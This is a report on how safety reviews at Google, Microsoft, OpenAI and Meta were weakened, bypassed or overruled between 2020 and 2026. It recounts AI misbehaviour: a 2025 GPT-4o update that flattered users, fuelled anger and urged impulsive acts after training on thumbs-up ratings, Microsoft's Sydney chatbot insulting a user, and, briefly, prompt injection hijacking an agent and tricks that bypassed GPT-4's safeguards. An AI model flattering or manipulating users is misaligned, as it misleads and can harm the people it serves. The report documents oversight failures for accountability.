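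The explanation would be more convincing if Google had set the rules for experiments before it needed them. Employees told Bloomberg that, after the code red, Google's leaders decided the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an experiment. If so, the label was one way competition weakened review. Calling a product an experiment also does not explain why reviewers should have to leave out their conclusion, since executives can reject a recommendation after reading it, and even a limited trial can be too dangerous to run.

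Some evidence also supports another explanation, that review at Google had always been weak and the race with OpenAI only exposed it. The lending refusal concerned a single client and came from Google Cloud, where review was mandatory. Most other products were reviewed only if a team asked. Google's ethics researchers had also lost influence well before ChatGPT. The company pushed out the leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru in December 2020 and Margaret Mitchell in February 2021, after blocking their paper warning about large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In 2021 Google promised to double its AI ethics research team, but in January 2023 it laid off at least three people working on responsible AI, including the head of governance and programs.

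Microsoft's actions are harder to attribute to ChatGPT because they came before its release. In the first half of 2022, ethicists and other employees warned in several documents that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. That summer, chief executive Satya Nadella decided that the technology was ready and pressed every product team to adopt it. In October, Microsoft moved most members of its Ethics and Society team, one of its largest groups working on technology ethics, to other parts of the company.

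Microsoft launched the chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023 and laid off the remaining members of Ethics and Society in March. That month Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote in an internal email seen by The New York Times that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry now about problems the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term. The effect on cautious employees was similar at both companies, although Microsoft was trying to get ahead and Google was afraid of falling behind.

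Microsoft's reviewers had an additional difficulty because OpenAI had built the model. Three people involved in the work said ethics experts could not get answers about the data OpenAI had used. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, replied that key people did have access to the data, that experts across the company had worked on Bing, and that linking the chatbot to search results had made it more accurate. She said hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. Microsoft also shared a safety board with OpenAI.

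Competition most likely weakened review at both companies, mainly by changing what executives wanted. The review committees had never had the power to block a product that top management wanted to release. Nobody had to test that limit while the executives were themselves nervous about chatbots, as Google's were in 2020.

### Review at Microsoft now

Microsoft has since made its process larger and more formal. Its Sensitive Uses team has handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, according to Microsoft. Nearly 30% of the cases in the year to June 2026 were products built for particular customers, the same kind of work as the California police request. The figures do not include how many submissions the team turned down.

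A recent example is Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars for office workers. Its ability to act for users triggered a Sensitive Uses review, in which the reviewers and Microsoft's red team identified the main dangers, including that hidden instructions in a web page or document could hijack the agent. The product team then required the user's approval before Cowork sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission. Microsoft offered the agent to a limited group in March 2026 and made it generally available in June. The review probably influenced the design, although the product team might have added an approval step anyway.

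Microsoft's Responsible AI Council now oversees the whole programme. Smith and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, lead it, and its members are vice presidents from every part of the business, including sales. The council meets quarterly, a schedule better suited to setting general policy than to reviewing a launch due within a week. A committee of the company's board also receives regular reports on AI.

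Microsoft has pledged to pause the development and deployment of an advanced model if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce. It made the pledge in its filing for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a scheme in which companies describe how they manage AI risks. Microsoft itself judges what counts as sufficient.

### The councils at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, which builds Google's main AI models, now has a Launch Review forum that "approves model releases", according to Google (2026). Products built on those models go through separate checks, including a central review by risk experts and forums for particular kinds of application. Google says it reviews these launches "systematically". If it does so in practice, it has largely fixed the weakness that employees described in 2023, when most product reviews were voluntary.

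A chatbot like Bard would now face one review of its model and another of the product. The forum approves releases and can presumably block them, whereas Gennai's reviewers in 2023, by her account, were not supposed to say whether Bard should launch.

Google has also created an AGI Futures Council, in which senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board discuss AI risk. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. Google says the council complements the forums that deal with particular launches, so it probably influences any one release only indirectly.

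For the most severe dangers, the reviewers use Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a set of protocols built around capability thresholds. The laboratory published the first version in May 2024. The second, from February 2025, called for tests of how close a model is to each threshold and for safeguards against misuse, according to AGORA's summary, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025). Flynn, King and Dragan announced the third version that September in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), saying that the laboratory was covering more kinds of risk and refining how it assessed them.

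Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (April 2026) added a section on governance. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the update overall but called the new section "thin" and found that the framework still relied on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Google DeepMind says it involves outside parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves the decision to the company unless a law requires outside involvement.

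## Reviews bypassed or outweighed at OpenAI, 2022 to 2025

OpenAI built the model behind Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and the two companies shared a committee, the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), to approve their most capable models. Under the rules, neither company could deploy such a model without the board's approval, which gave it more formal power than Axon's ethics board or Google's outside council. Yet in late 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4, the first model that qualified for review, on members of the public in India without asking the board. In 2024 OpenAI's safety staff had only about a week for the main tests on a new model, and in 2025 the company trusted favourable user ratings over the doubts of expert testers.

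### A joint board with the power to approve

Microsoft described the arrangement in a statement for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit. The companies had set up the board's processes in 2021, before any law required such a review. They agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or use in a product. For each review, staff documented how they had identified, measured and reduced risks. Microsoft then did its own review of the finished product, where it could add protections.

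In a parallel statement, OpenAI (2023) wrote that the board "approves decisions by either party" to deploy models above the threshold. The board had no say in whether to train a model. OpenAI called GPT-4 the "first eligible deployment" and said it was using lessons from the GPT-4 review to design its Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI did not name the board's members or give the threshold. Ten months later, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (2024) wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to request the threshold, an account of how the board reached decisions, and a flowchart showing who could veto a release and when someone could overrule them. Without a list of members, it is hard to tell whether the board consisted of safety specialists or of the executives who wanted the launch.

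### The test in India

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had replied, "you are irrelevant and doomed." Reporters picked up the post in February 2023, after Microsoft had launched its new Bing chatbot and a New York Times journalist had published a disturbing conversation with it. Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies in the post were authentic but found them similar to those users were now getting. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor to the new Bing.

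That month a Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. The statement did not rule out a later switch to GPT-4, but it gave readers no reason to suspect one.

In a June 2024 New York Times story carried by the NZ Herald, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently resigned as a governance researcher at OpenAI, said some employees there believed the Indian version of Bing had contained the unreleased GPT-4. He said he had been told that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval first. By his account, the board found out through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

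Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, denied this. He said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that a predecessor to the safety board had reviewed and approved the first GPT-4 release in early 2023. The accusation looked weak while the denial stood. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that it was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the story, but added that confidentiality agreements might explain why employees had offered so little detail.

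Microsoft then changed its account. By August, Warren and Trahan had written that the company denied the test "before reversing course" and had referred to its "admission" that an early version of GPT-4 ran in India before safety approval.

More support came in 2026, at the trial of OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's shift toward commercial business. According to NeuronFeed, Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board had evaluated it. Kokotajlo had heard the story secondhand, and Campbell may have too, so Microsoft's own admission is the best evidence.

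Shaw's mention of a predecessor board does not help Microsoft much, because the company said in 2023 that the joint review processes dated from 2021. Some version of the board should therefore have been available to consult in November 2022. The small size of the test might be a better defence. Search companies constantly try out features on small groups of users, and the staff who ran this trial may not have thought of it as a deployment, even though people in India were using a working chatbot.

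OpenAI's testers were probably still at work at the time. The company hired about 50 academics and other experts in 2022 to spend six months looking for weaknesses in GPT-4, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023). One of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, got the model to suggest a new nerve agent.

The process failed in this case because nobody asked the board for approval. Microsoft already had the model, and the companies apparently had nothing in place to keep it offline until the board approved it. A board in that position depends on people remembering or choosing to consult it. Microsoft has not publicly identified who authorised the test.

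By going ahead, Microsoft also deprived the board of evidence. If members had known about the trial in advance, they could have asked to see the complaints from India before considering a wider release. It is unclear whether the reviewers who approved the 2023 launch ever saw those complaints. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, OpenAI separately warned Microsoft about the risks of building a Bing chatbot on the unreleased model, but Microsoft launched the chatbot anyway.

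### What OpenAI's directors heard

OpenAI's directors sat above the joint board but seem to have known little about its work. In the winter of 2022, Altman told them that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that the DSB had approved only one. This account comes from a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, as summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. According to a second summary, TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), Altman also failed to tell the directors about the India test.

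Hagey relied on insiders, and some of the people involved had an interest in justifying their later actions against Altman. Altman could also have mistaken a pending approval for a finished one. Still, Toner did not notice the discrepancy at once, which suggests that the directors had no regular source of information on the DSB's decisions except Altman.

Nathan Labenz, one of GPT-4's outside testers, formed a similar impression. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, he recalled that the board did not know about the tricks that bypassed GPT-4's safeguards and had not tried the model before its early release.

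In November 2023 the directors fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Toner later said that Altman could always give an innocuous-sounding explanation, but after years of this the four directors who removed him "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune, 2024). The India test was one of the red flags that led to the firing, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026).

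The directors had other reasons too. Senior executives had complained about Altman's management, and Toner said he had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. At the 2026 trial, Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified that she was concerned Altman was not forthcoming enough for the board's unusual structure to work. In his own testimony, Altman rejected Musk's claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had effectively tried to "steal a charity", according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). That claim was about OpenAI's for-profit structure, so his answer does not settle what he told the directors about GPT-4.

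Most employees threatened to quit unless Altman returned, and he was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats. The directors had the legal power to dismiss a chief executive they no longer trusted, but they could not run the company without its staff. The firing also came too late to influence the launch of GPT-4, which had been on the market for eight months.

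### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. According to Tong's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions*, the framework created the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and let the board reverse executives' release decisions. The company's first big chance to use the new system was GPT-4o, the model that was to power ChatGPT.

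OpenAI's leaders set a launch date in May 2024. Three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post that some of the safety team felt pressure to speed through the new tests to meet that date. The company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began, "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch", one of the three complained. Testers compressed the evaluations into a week, despite objections from employees. The Sun Journal carried the Post's story that July. Fortune (2024) later put the testing time at nine days.

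A representative of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, also spoke to the Post anonymously. He agreed that the evaluations had taken a week and that the timing had been "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them. His team had anticipated the problem, and in April he and company leaders, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

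The team then rehearsed so that it could start testing as soon as it received the final model. It arranged for human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have limited time to analyse the results.

Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively, internally and externally, and had initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work.

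In its submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI reported that more than 100 external red teamers had worked on GPT-4o, twice as many as on GPT-4. They came from 29 countries, spoke 45 languages between them, and had access to successive versions of the model for several months.

The employees, however, objected to the time allowed for the Preparedness Framework evaluations, which test for catastrophic dangers such as help with biological weapons. The team could not run these evaluations on the final model until it existed. Months of work on earlier versions are only a partial substitute, because further training can change what a model does.

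The rush probably did not let a dangerous model through. Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and nobody the Post quoted claimed that the tests had missed anything serious. The fallback plan was a sensible precaution, but it also suggests how firmly the leaders were holding to the date. If GPT-4o had failed, OpenAI would still have launched in May, but with a different version.

The plan also depended on reviewers recognising a bad result quickly. They can spot a clear failure in a day, but an advisory group is more useful when the results are ambiguous and its members want another experiment. Unlike the DSB in India, the SAG was consulted, but OpenAI gave it too little time for that kind of review. The Post did not report what the SAG recommended or whether it asked for a delay.

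Most of the public criticism came after the launch. Jan Leike, who had led a team working on the dangers of far more advanced AI, resigned within days and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, an engineer who had left in February, said he had seen a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. Warren and Trahan observed that OpenAI employees seemed to raise concerns publicly only after a product was released.

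Employees had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign and was prepared to give up about $1.7 million, most of his net worth. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and it dropped the clause after Vox reported on it. Axon's advisers could put pressure on the company by resigning publicly, but an OpenAI employee who did the same might have lost that equity.

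OpenAI promised to allow more time in future. "After that, we said, 'Let's not do it again,'" the preparedness representative said. Soon after the launch, the company announced its board's Safety and Security Committee.

### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The software developer Simon Willison criticised that post as "relatively thin". He was much happier with OpenAI's 2 May post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which he compared to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025).

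The problem began in training. OpenAI trains its updates partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, the company scores them using several "reward signals", and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and their relative weights help determine how the finished model behaves.

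For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This feedback is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

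The new model then went through OpenAI's usual checks. Offline evaluations, which use prepared questions to measure personality and abilities such as mathematics and coding, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of users on the old one. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned deliberate misuse. None of the checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

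OpenAI also has experienced employees talk to each new model, an exercise it informally calls a "vibe check". Some of these testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone. It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

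In this case the reviewers were heard, but favourable test results outweighed their judgement. Those results were weaker evidence than they looked, because the offline tests did not cover the problem and the A/B test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just used in training. A company that trains a model to please users and then checks whether they are pleased is unlikely to discover that the model pleases them too much. For example, someone who asks whether to quit a job tomorrow may well prefer an encouraging answer, and will have rated it long before finding out whether the advice was good. The testers' judgement was valuable because it did not depend on those ratings.

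The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. People who test every new model often find something odd, and OpenAI did not say how many earlier updates had drawn similar remarks and turned out fine. If most had, ignoring a vague complaint was a reasonable risk. But OpenAI could have waited a few days to find out what was bothering the testers. The delay would have done the company little harm, whereas a mistake would reach hundreds of millions of people.

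OpenAI withdrew the update within roughly five days. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours and could not help anyone who had already acted on the model's encouragement.

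### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI acknowledged that it had reviewed its models' general behaviour less formally than the dangers it already tracked. It promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability and made-up facts, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence came from indirect measurements or testers' judgement and A/B tests looked good.

The company also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before release. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. It concluded that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to explain the known limitations of even small updates.

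The commitment to block launches on qualitative evidence addresses the mistake most directly, because testers would no longer need numbers to back up a concern. But OpenAI did not say how serious an objection must be to block a launch, who weighs it, or whether that person must give reasons for launching anyway. The post-mortem also attributes the decision to approve the April update only to "we" and does not mention the SAG.

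The testers' warnings are still not binding under the new policy. If they report that a model feels slightly off, the same managers could again decide that this is not serious enough to stop the launch.

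## Expert advice and internal approval at Meta

Experts advising Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, worried that certain Instagram filters could harm teenage girls. Their concern was much more specific than that of OpenAI's testers, who could not say exactly what was wrong with the update they disliked. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, allowed the filters in 2020 because he wanted stronger evidence of harm. Meta's lawyers, policy staff, engineers and chief ethicist later approved rules that let its chatbots have romantic conversations with children.

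### The cosmetic surgery filters

Some Instagram filters altered people's faces in photos and videos to imitate the results of cosmetic surgery. Instagram had temporarily banned these filters by 2019, when executives proposed to "disallow effects that mimic plastic surgery", according to a Massachusetts lawsuit described in The Hill's *Zuckerberg ‘vetoed,’ ‘ignored’ plans to boost teen well-being on Meta platforms*.

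Teams working on policy, communications and well-being wanted to keep the ban while they gathered more data on possible harm to teenage girls. Nick Clegg, then Meta's vice president of global affairs, thought that if the company lifted the ban, "we would - rightly - be accused of putting growth over responsibility". Lawyers later showed the emails in court, as Reuters reported in The Star's *Instagram chief defends youth mental health decisions at trial* (2026).

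Other executives had doubts about the ban. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, was not sure there was enough data showing harm and suggested that Zuckerberg might want to review the proposal first. John Hegeman, another senior executive, warned that a blanket ban could make Meta less competitive in Asian markets. The rule was also hard to write. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that the company had tried to allow only effects that people could achieve with makeup. "In practice, we had trouble defining that line," he said, according to Rolling Stone India.

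Zuckerberg was due to discuss the proposal at a meeting in April 2020. According to the Massachusetts complaint, the meeting was cancelled the day before. The complaint says that, that same day, he vetoed the proposed ban by email and told staff to "relax" or "lift" the temporary ban. More than 30 states made similar allegations in a federal lawsuit. They said he had received memos about Meta's consultations with independent experts on eating disorders and body dysmorphia, a condition in which people fixate on supposed flaws in their appearance. Aarons and Mekelburg (2023) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg opposed banning plastic surgery filters* that the states accused him of dismissing the concerns as "paternalistic".

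At a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026, the lawyer Mark Lanier said that Meta had consulted 18 outside experts and that all of them had raised concerns, according to Education Week (2026). Lanier represented a 20-year-old woman who was suing Meta and Google over harm to her mental health. Fortune (2026) described the experts as a panel that Meta had convened. Raising a concern is weaker than recommending a ban, so the clearest support for keeping the ban came from Meta's own staff.

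Zuckerberg let creators make some of the filters, but not ones that mimicked surgical "nip and tuck lines". *Mark Zuckerberg and his Ray-Ban entourage have their day in court* (Feiner, 2026) reports that Instagram would not make the permitted filters itself or recommend them to users. In 2023 Meta said it banned filters that directly promoted cosmetic surgery, changes in skin colour or extreme weight loss. Zuckerberg overruled the staff who wanted to keep the full ban, but their warnings and the experts' may have contributed to the remaining limits.

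### Zuckerberg's case for allowing them

Zuckerberg explained the decision when he testified in Los Angeles on 18 February 2026. He said he had reviewed the research and did not think the evidence of harm was strong enough to justify limiting what people could express. Staff concerned with well-being, he said, "weren't able to show any data that I found compelling". He described the final policy as a balance that let people express themselves, according to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026). Platformer's *The infinite scroll goes on trial*, quoting the Financial Times, reports that he also testified that there was a "high bar" for demonstrating harm and called the restrictions "overbearing".

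He had given much the same explanation in a 2025 deposition, which a New Mexico jury watched in March 2026. In it, he said that none of the anecdotal examples people had used amounted to clear evidence that the filters would be harmful (Lee, 2026, *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*).

Zuckerberg's argument has some force, since many people use filters for fun and a company that banned every feature that worried somebody would have to ban many. He also denied that growth had been a big factor, since the filters were not hugely popular. Hegeman's email shows that at least one executive was thinking about competition, but not that competition decided the matter for Zuckerberg.

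The weakness in Zuckerberg's decision was its standard of proof. Another Meta executive wrote to him that she respected the decision but disagreed with it, citing the risks and her own daughter's experience of body dysmorphia. She added, "There won't be hard data to prove causal harm for many years." If she was right, nobody could have met his standard in 2020. Requiring clear evidence of harm before restricting a new feature favours launching it, since much of the evidence can come only from people who have already used it.

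To get around this problem, the staff had proposed keeping the ban while they collected more data. A ban would have made it harder to study the filters on Instagram, but Meta has pointed out that every major social platform has filters, so researchers could have studied people who used them elsewhere. Zuckerberg could also have set a date for ending the ban if the evidence remained weak.

The staff had an advantage that safety bodies often lack, because the temporary ban was already in force and the filters would stay off Instagram unless someone acted. But this mattered little because the chief executive could end the ban with an email. According to the states, Zuckerberg held the veto and used it against a safety measure. He did not publicly defend the decision in detail until almost six years later, when an opposing lawyer questioned him.

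In March 2026 the Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable and awarded $6 million. Jurors did not find Zuckerberg credible, according to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*. The woman had also blamed features such as infinite scroll and video autoplay, so the verdict does not establish that the filters alone harmed her.

According to Law360's *Zuckerberg Waved Off Filter Criticism, Tenn. Jury Hears*, a former Meta executive who had overseen responsible innovation told a Tennessee jury that Zuckerberg had shut out her views on the harm the filters could do to teenagers. She also called the company's employees generally well intentioned about safety. Some of the states' allegations may never reach a verdict because Meta has settled with states, according to the page for ABC News' *Instagram executive takes the stand in Meta trial* (2026).

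### The chatbot rulebook

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, which runs to more than 200 pages, defined what behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. Global News published the story as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

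The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to describe a child as attractive. They did not allow it to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable, or to describe sexual actions to a child during role play. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* quotes the role-play limit. The standards also allowed chatbots to argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to write false stories about real people if they added a disclaimer.

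According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved these rules. Meta confirmed the document was authentic. Andy Stone, a company spokesman, said the examples involving children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that Meta should never have allowed such conversations. He acknowledged that the company had enforced its ban on them inconsistently.

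Zuckerberg rejected the concerns that experts and staff raised about the filters. By contrast, the people who could have objected to the chatbot rules approved them. Some may have missed the passages, and others may have objected in private and lost the argument. The list of approvals doesn't show which happened, but an executive who relied on it would have had reason to think the rules were sound.

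Stone's explanation suggests that the passages were mistakes. In a document of that length, a lawyer might check for legal risk and an engineer for whether a rule was workable, and each might assume that a colleague had considered the risk to children. But the rules separated romance from descriptions of sexual acts and treated children under 13 differently for some purposes. Somebody had evidently thought about where to put the limits, which makes a simple drafting error less likely.

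Meta's experience with social media may also have misled the reviewers. The standards included a note that they did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" answers, so they set a minimum. Companies often moderate users' posts this way, because they have to decide how much bad behaviour to tolerate. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that allowing a user to post troubling material is different from producing it. Meta had less excuse for tolerating bad answers from a chatbot, because those answers are the company's own product.

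In meetings in 2024, Zuckerberg scolded product managers for releasing digital companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring, according to two people cited in a Reuters report that Common Dreams quoted. Meta had no comment. The account does not connect those meetings to the passages about children, but employees who knew Zuckerberg's views had a reason to keep restrictions to a minimum.

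An error in a rulebook is particularly hard for later reviewers to correct. Contractors use Meta's standards to judge a chatbot's answers during training, and testers who used the same standards would have passed a chatbot that flirted with a child. Meta removed the passages about romance with children only after Reuters asked about them. At the time, it did not revise other passages that Reuters had flagged, and it declined to share the updated document. The Decoder reported that Meta later changed its chatbots to block conversations with teenagers about self-harm and romance.

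### Automating the risk reviews

Meta was already reducing the role of human reviewers when the rulebook became public. In May 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported, based on internal documents, that the company would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. These assessments cover questions such as whether a new feature could violate privacy, harm minors or spread false information.

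Human assessors previously had to approve an update before a product team could release it to billions of users. Under the new process, the team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself then verifies that it has met the requirements before launch. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team decides whether to request this review.

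Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", was auditing them, and still used "human expertise" for "novel and complex issues". But the documents showed that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. The company planned to leave decisions about products and data in the European Union with its Irish headquarters. In the United States, an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission had made privacy reviews compulsory.

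There is a reasonable case for automation. Most updates to an app are probably minor, and assessors who spend less time on those can spend more on the difficult ones. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told Allyn and Bond that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, but that people should still check the systems.

Product teams may be the wrong people to decide which launches need human review. Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch. Zvika Krieger, the company's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers "are not privacy experts" and that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises. A team that has overlooked a danger will not mention it in a questionnaire or see any need to request a human review. An audit might reveal the mistake, but possibly only after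 the feature has reached users.

EPIC, an American privacy group, argued that AI cannot accurately assess a product's social risks or overcome flawed policies at Meta. The chatbot rulebook is poor evidence for the first claim, because people approved it. It supports the second claim much better, because an automated reviewer that faithfully applied those standards would have allowed the romantic conversations every time.

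### What the Oversight Board can and cannot decide

The Oversight Board's rulings on content bind Meta, but the board has no say over product launches. Its members are academics, media veterans and civil society figures, who hear selected appeals about whether Meta should remove a post or leave it up. Their recommendations on Meta's wider policies are not binding, according to Dawn. The board selected its first cases in October 2020, six months after Zuckerberg's decision on the filters, and could not have stopped the filters even if it had existed earlier.

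Meta can easily accept binding rulings on posts because restoring or removing one post hardly affects its business. Letting outsiders make binding decisions about a new product would be a much larger concession.

The recommendations have still had some effect. Meta ended what was effectively a blanket ban on using the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", for people it had designated as dangerous, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). After the board's guidance, Meta also gave users more specific notices when it removed their posts because governments had reported them for breaking local law. Turner reported in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026) that notification rates rose 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram over a year.

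By 31 December 2025 Meta had responded to 326 recommendations from the Oversight Board, though a response does not necessarily mean agreement. The most recent overall implementation rate comes from a blog, mr-branding's *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025), which states that 75% of more than 300 recommendations had been implemented and attributes the figure to the board's December 2025 report. The figure may include partial changes, which the board counted together with full ones when it described an upward trend in its 2024 report.

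Meta also published the status of the 89 recommendations it tracked in the second half of 2025. It listed 21 as complete, 49 as in progress, 17 as long term and two as having no further updates. Only six of the 43 recommendations about the content of its policies were complete, which suggests that changing the rules can take a long time. The low overall completion rate is consistent with the 75%, because these recommendations are a fraction of the total and Meta had presumably finished with many of the others earlier.

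The board may review Meta's largest decisions only after they have been made. In April 2025 it criticised a content policy overhaul that Zuckerberg had already announced. Meta had loosened its restrictions on insulting gay people and women and stopped proactively scanning for less severe violations. The board made 17 recommendations, including better enforcement of the rules on bullying and harassment, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025).

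The board also depends on money that Meta puts into a trust. In May 2026 the company committed enough to keep the board running through 2028, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). The trust gives members some protection if they displease Meta, at least until the next round of funding.

The board's work has recently moved a little closer to product decisions. In the second half of 2025, it agreed to advise on the worldwide expansion of Community Notes, a feature that lets users add context to other people's posts. Its advice covers what Meta should consider before introducing the feature in more countries, so it could influence the rollout.

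## OpenAI's wellbeing council and the plan for erotic chat, 2025 to 2026

On 14 October 2025 OpenAI introduced a council of outside experts on mental health and child development. Within hours Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for adults. In January 2026 the company told the council it intended to go ahead, and the members unanimously objected. OpenAI kept working on the feature, known as "adult mode", but put it on hold indefinitely in late March. The council fared better than the staff who opposed Instagram's cosmetic surgery filters, but it is doubtful how much it influenced OpenAI's decision, because some investors and employees also objected and the company's age checks were unreliable.

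### An advisory role

OpenAI began consulting many of the experts informally earlier in 2025. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, OpenAI said that the council would advise on its product, research and policy decisions, but that "OpenAI remains accountable for the choices we make". OpenAI thus accepted responsibility for its decisions, but it also remained free to reject the council's advice. Axon had promised to talk to its ethics board before launching a product that raised ethical concerns. OpenAI made no such promise when it announced the council, and did not commit to answering the council's advice or publishing it.

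The council had eight members, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. By June 2026, OpenAI's announcement, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), listed only six and did not explain the difference. David Bickham studies young people's use of social media, and Mathilde Cerioli studies how AI affects children's development. Munmun De Choudhury and David Mohr work on technology and mental health. Tracy Dennis-Tiwary is a psychologist who also designs digital games for mental health, and Robert Ross is a former paediatrician who ran a health foundation.

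The council's members first met OpenAI's teams in person the week before the announcement. Some had already helped the company choose which parental controls to build first and how to word an alert to parents whose child seemed to be in distress. A company can easily accept such advice because it improves a product the company has already decided to build. But the members questioned whether OpenAI should release erotic chat at all.

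### Altman's promise

In his announcement on X, Altman wrote that OpenAI had heavily restricted ChatGPT to protect people with mental health problems, and could now "safely relax the restrictions in most cases", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again*. Erotica for verified adults would follow in December, alongside wider age checks.

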